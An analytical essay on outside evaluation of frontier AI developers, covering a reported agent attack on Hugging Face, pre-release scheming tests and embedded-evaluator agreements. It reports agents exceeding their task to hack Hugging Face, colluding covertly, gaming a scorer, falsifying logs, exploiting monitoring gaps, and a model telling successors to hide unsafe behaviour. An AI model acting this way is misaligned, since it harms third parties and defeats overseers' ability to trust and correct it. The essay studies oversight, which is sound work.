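In that evaluation, METR (2026) could query the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. But the result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and whether it counted cheated attempts as failures, counted them as successes or left them out. METR disclosed this problem and the fact that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

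Apollo Research tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming, in which the reason to scheme comes from the model's immediate situation. It compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of Sol. Apollo's summary, dated 9 July on *A Science of Scheming*, reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than those models. This was consistent with OpenAI's decision to release Sol, but Apollo did not say that the model was safe.

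On 22 September METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it conducted in partnership with Anthropic. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts access and computing credits from developers for such work but no payment. Even a perfect test of Opus 5.5 would not have covered the other models Anthropic was running. Between July and October the company finished training three models that it had not released by early November, and METR learned about their effect on research only through its 11-week review. In January 2025 METR had argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before the public uses them.

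### The Hugging Face investigation

The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was also one that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which had hired Greenblatt as a contractor.

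OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices but got six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had found.

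| Visit | Purpose | Transcripts available | Limit on AI use (tokens per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First investigation | About 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | Clarify how OpenAI had built the datasets; run more experiments | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | Fill gaps in the data | A further, overlapping set of 1,196, picked by searching for agents that had used the main message board | 400 million |

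The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would together be about as long as 10,000 novels. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of it and select passages for them to check. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

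Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks they could not solve as instructed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs had no flaw exploitable in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method, so they started looking for ways to fool the scorer.

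According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The correction matters for preventing another attack, because a developer worried about theft would guard the answers more closely, and that would not have helped much here since the agents already had them. Removing the impossible tasks and finding out why the models went so far to get a passing score might help more.

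The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, future auditors will have to consider that a model may have edited the logs they are reading. Cotra's own view, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the incident was a major warning shot.

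### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI's terms for the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its own internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The outside investigation therefore explains a good deal about how the models behaved but very little about whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments. The terms also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

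The day before the agreement, METR had said publicly that a thorough investigation should explain what motives lay behind a model's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning, but not their training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask the company for the data they wanted. They also could not query the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see what set off the behaviour.

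To check how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, but because many transcripts had gaps, they had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but could not rule this out, since agents had gained administrator rights over the server before OpenAI copied the data.

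The AI agents that did most of the reading made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of the attackers submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too serious, because the other agents had approved the plan.

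GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that this method would fail if the models really were conspiring. A commentary in Semafor judged that the episode fell short of the hope that AI will help people against rogue AI. The investigators had already written that without AI they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had. Giving part of the material to another company's model would be a partial safeguard, because that model would be less likely to have the same biases.

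OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from allowing such investigations in future had affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

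OpenAI published its own report the same day. It was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis and that it had brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not confirm its claims. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an outside stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them but the evaluators had not verified this.

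### Do such reviews give false assurance?

One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without facing the scrutiny. Other critics worry that a favourable review may do harm by making a board or government less careful about a model the reviewers could not properly assess.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates this worry. Apollo's favourable summary is dated 9 July, and two days later instances of Sol were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who took the summary to mean that Sol would not do anything alarming was mistaken. Apollo itself was not wrong, because it had only compared Sol with other models on one kind of catastrophic behaviour. OpenAI ran the hacking test with some of Sol's safeguards deliberately switched off, and the attack grew out of cooperation among hundreds of agents, most of them instances of a different model.

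A model's results on one test may not reliably predict even its results on another. In a research note, Apollo reported that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict results on its scheming tests. It is presumably harder to predict what a model will do over months of real work, with tools and colleagues that no tester anticipated.

Comparing each model with the last can also hide a gradual change. In November 2025 Apollo judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. It then found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to recent models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.4 comparable to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5 not substantially riskier than models including GPT-5.4. If each of four new models were 10% riskier than the one before, an evaluator might never call the increase substantial, yet the fourth would be 46% riskier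 than the model that preceded all four. Some tests also become too easy to measure further gains in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research.

A model that recognises a test creates a worse problem, because it may behave well only while someone is checking. Apollo found strong signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and evidence that the model deliberately underperformed. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had yet seen. Testers can sometimes, but not always, spot this awareness in the chain of thought. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so.

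Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would commit sabotage if it had the opportunity. Her test exposes such a model 80% of the time, and a harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test three times out of four and then behaves well. The test exposes it only 20% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 17%. The evaluator would see the same pass in both cases, and she may not know which case she is in.

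As with black-box tests, a bad result is still informative, so the objection is only to relying on good results. It applies much less to METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning, or to its analysis of years of benchmark scores, because the evaluators did not depend on a model behaving naturally in front of them. In the Hugging Face investigation, it applies mainly to the AI readers, since the attack itself was real.

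The evaluators have made many of these criticisms themselves, and have responded partly by looking at different evidence. METR now recommends examining a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment, and whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. Apollo wants outsiders to assess how a developer trains its models. Both proposals would require much more access than a few weeks with a finished model.

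Evaluators can also decline to give an opinion. In February 2026, Apollo refused to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal avoids false assurance, but this one did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

More often, evaluators publish their conclusion together with what they could not check. Wijk and colleagues list the excluded questions, the missing data and the errors their AI readers made, and most of the critics' objections on LessWrong draw on these admissions. Careful readers therefore had enough information to discount the findings. The admissions are less useful to people who see only a headline or a sentence in a company's announcement. Developers could help by quoting the main limits whenever they cite a review. For example, a developer citing Apollo's finding on Sol would add that it was a comparison with earlier models.

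The evaluator also needs permission to describe the limits of the review. OpenAI agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the scope and conditions of their work in general terms. Without that agreement, readers might never have learned that the review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. An evaluator who cannot get such an agreement can still decline the work.

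## How independent are the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic?

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask the company for all their data. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for longer, with access to its internal systems and staff, so they can look for evidence themselves. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators and give them roughly the access an employee has. OpenAI has since agreed to a narrower arrangement. Anthropic has repeated the promise but has published few of the rules needed to judge whether it is keeping it.

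### Why put an evaluator inside the company?

Developers used to bring in outside testers after a model had been trained and was nearly ready for release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Those testers could see how the model behaved but not how it came to behave that way. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gives the example of a test for whether a model resists shutdown. A model might do well because its developer trained it to pass that particular test, and only someone with access to the training records could tell.

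The nearest precedent is the resident inspector at a nuclear power plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations government inspectors at every commercial plant, and the law gives them the same access as regular plant employees. The Commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, so that she doesn't grow too close to the people she inspects. The plant's owner cannot pick the inspector, choose whom she talks to or edit her report. An embedded AI evaluator has none of these legal rights. She works there at the developer's invitation, under a contract the developer helped write.

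Even a resident inspector can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors were on site.

Two evaluators had already tried working inside OpenAI before its chief executive made any promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security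 limits and act with all of a user's permissions.

A tester who could only send requests to a finished model would have had little chance of finding either flaw, so this is good evidence that inside access helps. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

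Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees noticed the weak monitoring and told executives, who carried on with the tests. Many AI safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack. An observer might well have noticed the weak monitoring too, but would have made a difference only if she could take the warning to someone willing to stop the tests, or make it public.

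### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers should slow down so that safety measures can catch up. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models act as intended. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

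These words leave a lot open, because a new sales recruit and a senior safety researcher are both employees but can see very different things. Six days later, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter that offered a stricter definition. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is from the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except where this would expose the data of customers and other third parties.

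The signatories also set conditions for evaluators' independence, what they may publish and how the company must treat them. Some signatories have a stake in these rules. Jacob Steinhardt, for instance, runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that evaluates AI models, and a ban on evaluators with other business ties to the developer would exclude some of Transluce's larger competitors. Other signatories are academics with less obvious commercial interests. The conditions also resemble those in other kinds of auditing.

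On 22 September, OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors, naming four areas to assess and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that a hacker could exploit, and researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker time to repair them. It makes less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, since publishing that would not help anyone attack its systems.

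### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting companies, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the open letter appeared. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having "access comparable to an employee's". They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff.

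Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, which would go well beyond testing models. An evaluator who follows release decisions as they happen could find out when staff first suspected that a model had crossed a threshold. An outsider usually can't work that out from a published report.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

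Accenture already had a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell AI services based on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in a year.

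Accenture therefore has a reason to want Claude to look safe to its customers. This alone would disqualify it under the open letter's conditions, because an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports are looser about business ties. They prohibit reviewers from depending entirely on AI developers, a rule Accenture could plausibly meet because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic.

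Anthropic said no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, outsiders cannot tell whether Accenture may publish a critical finding, what Anthropic could remove from it, or what Accenture could do if an executive refused to hand over a document. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the agreement is not exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name other evaluators "in the coming weeks". Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would use its own money.

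METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's research, which ran from August to October, is a separate project. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review began well before the promise to embed evaluators. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. So the most detailed outside account of Anthropic so far comes from reviewers who had less access than Anthropic says embedded evaluators should have.

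### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the evaluators "embedded assessors" and has signed agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo had worked with OpenAI before. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

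| Assessor | Task | Team and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also test its monitoring again | Unknown | Unknown |
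| Transluce | Review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Unknown | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's project is the most ambitious of those with a published timetable. Six people working full-time for four months would put in 24 person-months, far more than the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's four questions about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to weaken the methods that keep it or a later model under control: whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone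 could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI recently reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To study such behaviour, Apollo can read relevant training code and data, see what OpenAI rewarded the model for, and query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Apollo could compare earlier and later copies to see when the behaviour appeared.

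METR will concentrate on one OpenAI training run. It may choose its own priorities within that run, search the records for behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, and design experiments to provoke more of it. METR has a good deal of freedom within this scope, but OpenAI had to agree to the scope itself. If METR finds no problems in the run, it will have learned little about OpenAI's other models.

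Transluce can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and see their raw chains of thought. It can also read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and run some of its own tests. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

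Goodfire is closer to a specialist contractor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra expertise but thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but that is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe.

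All four tasks concern model behaviour and the tools for detecting it. None involves checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, for instance by comparing the Safety Advisory Group's advice with what executives decided. In this respect the pilot is narrower than what Amodei proposed and Altman said he would match. Even if all four assessors published favourable reports, readers would not know whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

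### Who the assessors may talk to

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI decides which employees the evaluators may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says staff interviews "help you find your blind spots" but only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

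The rule about unapproved employees may do the most harm. An engineer who thinks her manager is hiding something cannot tell Apollo in confidence, because Apollo has to inform the company before discussing it properly with her. Few people would take that risk at OpenAI, which in October fired two researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators. A different rule could let her speak to Apollo first and let OpenAI check the draft report for confidential details later, which would protect secrets without exposing her.

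Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use at work. OpenAI has some reason for refusing, since staff messages contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. But an assessor might also learn from them that employees doubted a test result before management accepted it. OpenAI could give assessors access to the channels used by the teams they are assessing, or let them search for particular topics while an employee watches.

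Another restriction is that Apollo may publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring logs. If the logs were outside the agreed scope, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer said.

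This rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and a good auditor looks for a second source anyway. But OpenAI also controls access to many of the possible second sources.

### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Some press coverage suggests that OpenAI can decide what the assessors conclude. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the "final say on much of what is being investigated". Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the assessors' access is largely correct. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each member of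 Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The two assessors, Apollo and Transluce, have more control over their conclusions, and OpenAI has no general veto over unfavorable ones. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it might make the company look bad. Transluce has editorial control of its report. Both assessors can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

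OpenAI could still weaken an unfavourable report by withholding evidence for a permitted reason. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for deceiving people, the best evidence might be the training method itself, which OpenAI could legitimately call confidential. Apollo could publish the conclusion and say that the main evidence was missing. A reader who trusts Apollo would take this seriously, but OpenAI could dispute the finding, and no outsider could check who was right.

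Transluce also cannot publish any results, favourable or not, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that works much like a veto. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. This is a serious gap because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never meant to release.

Transluce can at least take such a finding to the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than relying on executives to pass on a warning, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so it is not an independent arbiter.

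OpenAI's protocols also require disclosure of conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which usually restrict what people may do for a while after they have seen a company's secrets. According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to a rival. A good cooling-off rule could ease that worry without limiting what evaluators see, but too long a restriction could deter the specialists whom the evaluators most need to hire.

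### The agreements against the minimum conditions

The table below compares both arrangements with the main conditions in the open letter. "Unknown" means the public has too little information to judge, though the developer may be meeting the condition in private.

| Minimum condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not own or govern the evaluator | Met | Met |
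| The two have no other significant business together | Unmet: they jointly sell services based on Claude | Apparently met by METR; unknown for the others |
| No payment depends on the findings | Unknown: Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Met by Transluce, which takes no payment for the pilot, and apparently by METR; unknown for Apollo and Goodfire |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Unknown | Partly met by Apollo and Transluce, within limits on what they can publish; unknown for METR and Goodfire |
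| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Unknown: Anthropic promised to name more | Met |
| The evaluator can disclose the terms of its access | Unknown | Met by Apollo and Transluce; unknown for METR and Goodfire |
| The developer can redact only to protect certain critical interests, and only for a limited time | Unknown | Unmet for Transluce, which cannot publish results on internal models; unknown for the others |
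| The evaluator can speak directly to the board | Unknown | Met for Transluce, through a board committee; unknown for the others |
| The evaluator has protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Unknown | Unknown |
| The evaluator has the access of a highly privileged employee | Promised, but unknown in practice | Unmet |

The entries on METR's funding are based on its own statement, reported by The Straits Times, that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, instead question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whether payment biases evaluators is a separate question from whether they can see the evidence.

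OpenAI's arrangement attracts more criticism partly because two of its assessors have published their terms in detail, so the criticism does not show that Anthropic's evaluator, Accenture, is more independent. Anthropic has promised better access than OpenAI has given, but it chose an evaluator with a clear conflict of interest, and most of the other terms are unknown. OpenAI chose at least three organisations with a record of research on AI risk, but restricted what they can see and say.

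Protection from retaliation is the condition that both companies could most easily clarify. An evaluator who expects the developer to sue her or end the project after a critical report has a reason to write a mild one. The signatories therefore ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the developer dislikes the findings. If the developers do not intend to retaliate, they would give up little by promising both in a short public statement.

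### OpenAI's answer to the critics

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, says the assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

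The industry has not agreed on a standard, as Anthropic has also pointed out, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published one, AEF-1. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. The open letter had also been public for two months when OpenAI announced its agreements. Even without an industry standard, OpenAI could know what Altman had promised, because it knows what access its own employees have.

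A lack of standards is a less likely explanation for the scope of METR's assessment. In October METR published a detailed proposal for assessing a developer's alignment, in which outside experts would ideally have access to the company's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it had agreed to would be "less expansive" than this proposal. OpenAI had a concrete description of what METR thought it needed, though it may have wanted to start smaller or to protect its training methods.

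A pilot is still a sensible way to begin, because each side needs to learn whether the secure workspace is usable, how long requests take and which restrictions are unnecessary. OpenAI's terms have also improved in one respect. In the July trial, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but Apollo and Transluce can now explain how redactions affect their conclusions. METR had a similar right in its review of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a table to show which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not.

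ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's promise, and worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing the stronger commitment with the weaker one. He is also glad the pilot exists, and considers its assessors credible and its questions useful. Both judgements seem right, since Apollo could discover something important in four months without the access Altman described, but OpenAI would still not have kept that promise.

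### Other developers and the first results

Other technology leaders, including Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September. Nadella warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight. As of late November, however, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced agreements comparable to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They may be negotiating in private, and they already use outside testers in other ways.

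Accenture's work at Anthropic and OpenAI's four-assessor pilot had also produced no published findings yet. Transluce was not due to start until December, and Apollo had not given a start date. Transluce's report should provide the first public evidence on OpenAI's claim that access will deepen, because it will list each request for more access and OpenAI's response.

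## Can an auditor stay honest when the audited company pays?

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission for access. Companies in other industries have hired and paid their own auditors for decades, and the evidence suggests that these auditors often make their reports too favorable. It also suggests that auditors become much more honest when someone other than the company chooses them and checks their work.

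### A model of the conflict

Suppose an auditor finds that a company has broken its safety rules. She can report this, or she can sign a clean report that she knows is false. An adverse report may lose her the client. A false one may come to light later and cost her fines, lawsuits and other clients. If she cares only about money, she will tell the truth when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens, *q* is the chance that an adverse report loses her the client, and *V* is what the client is worth to her.

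Suppose a client is worth $20 million to an auditor, and an adverse report has a 50% chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs her $10 million on average. If exposure for lying would cost her $50 million, honesty is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. At a 10% chance, lying costs her $5 million on average, which is $5 million less than honesty.

Each of the usual reforms changes one of the four terms:

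| Term | Reforms that change it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, the chance of losing the client | Someone else picks the auditor, or the company cannot cancel her contract | If *q* falls from 50% to 10%, honesty pays when the chance of exposure is above 4% |
| *V*, the value of the client | The auditor may not sell the company other services, or may work for it only for a few years | If *V* falls from $20 million to $5 million, honesty pays above 5% |
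| *L*, the loss on exposure | Fines, loss of a licence, liability to people who relied on the report | If *L* rises from $50 million to $100 million, honesty pays above 10% |
| *p*, the chance of exposure | Repeat checks by a second auditor, protection for whistleblowers | Honesty still pays only above 20%, but *p* is more likely to be that high |

Reforms are more effective in combination. If *q* falls to 10% and *V* to $5 million, a 1% chance of exposure is enough. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, because an auditor cannot lose more than it has. A court could order a non-profit auditor with $20 million to pay $100 million, but the last $80 million would add no deterrence.

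Most auditors have a conscience and some professional pride, so the model probably understates their honesty. But it also leaves out that a false report can be cheaper to produce than a true one, since nobody has to do the measurements. And an auditor can be biased without deciding to lie, for instance by giving a client she likes the benefit of the doubt.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

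Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the price. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

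The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
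- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

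The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but independent back-checks found 59% of them above it. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

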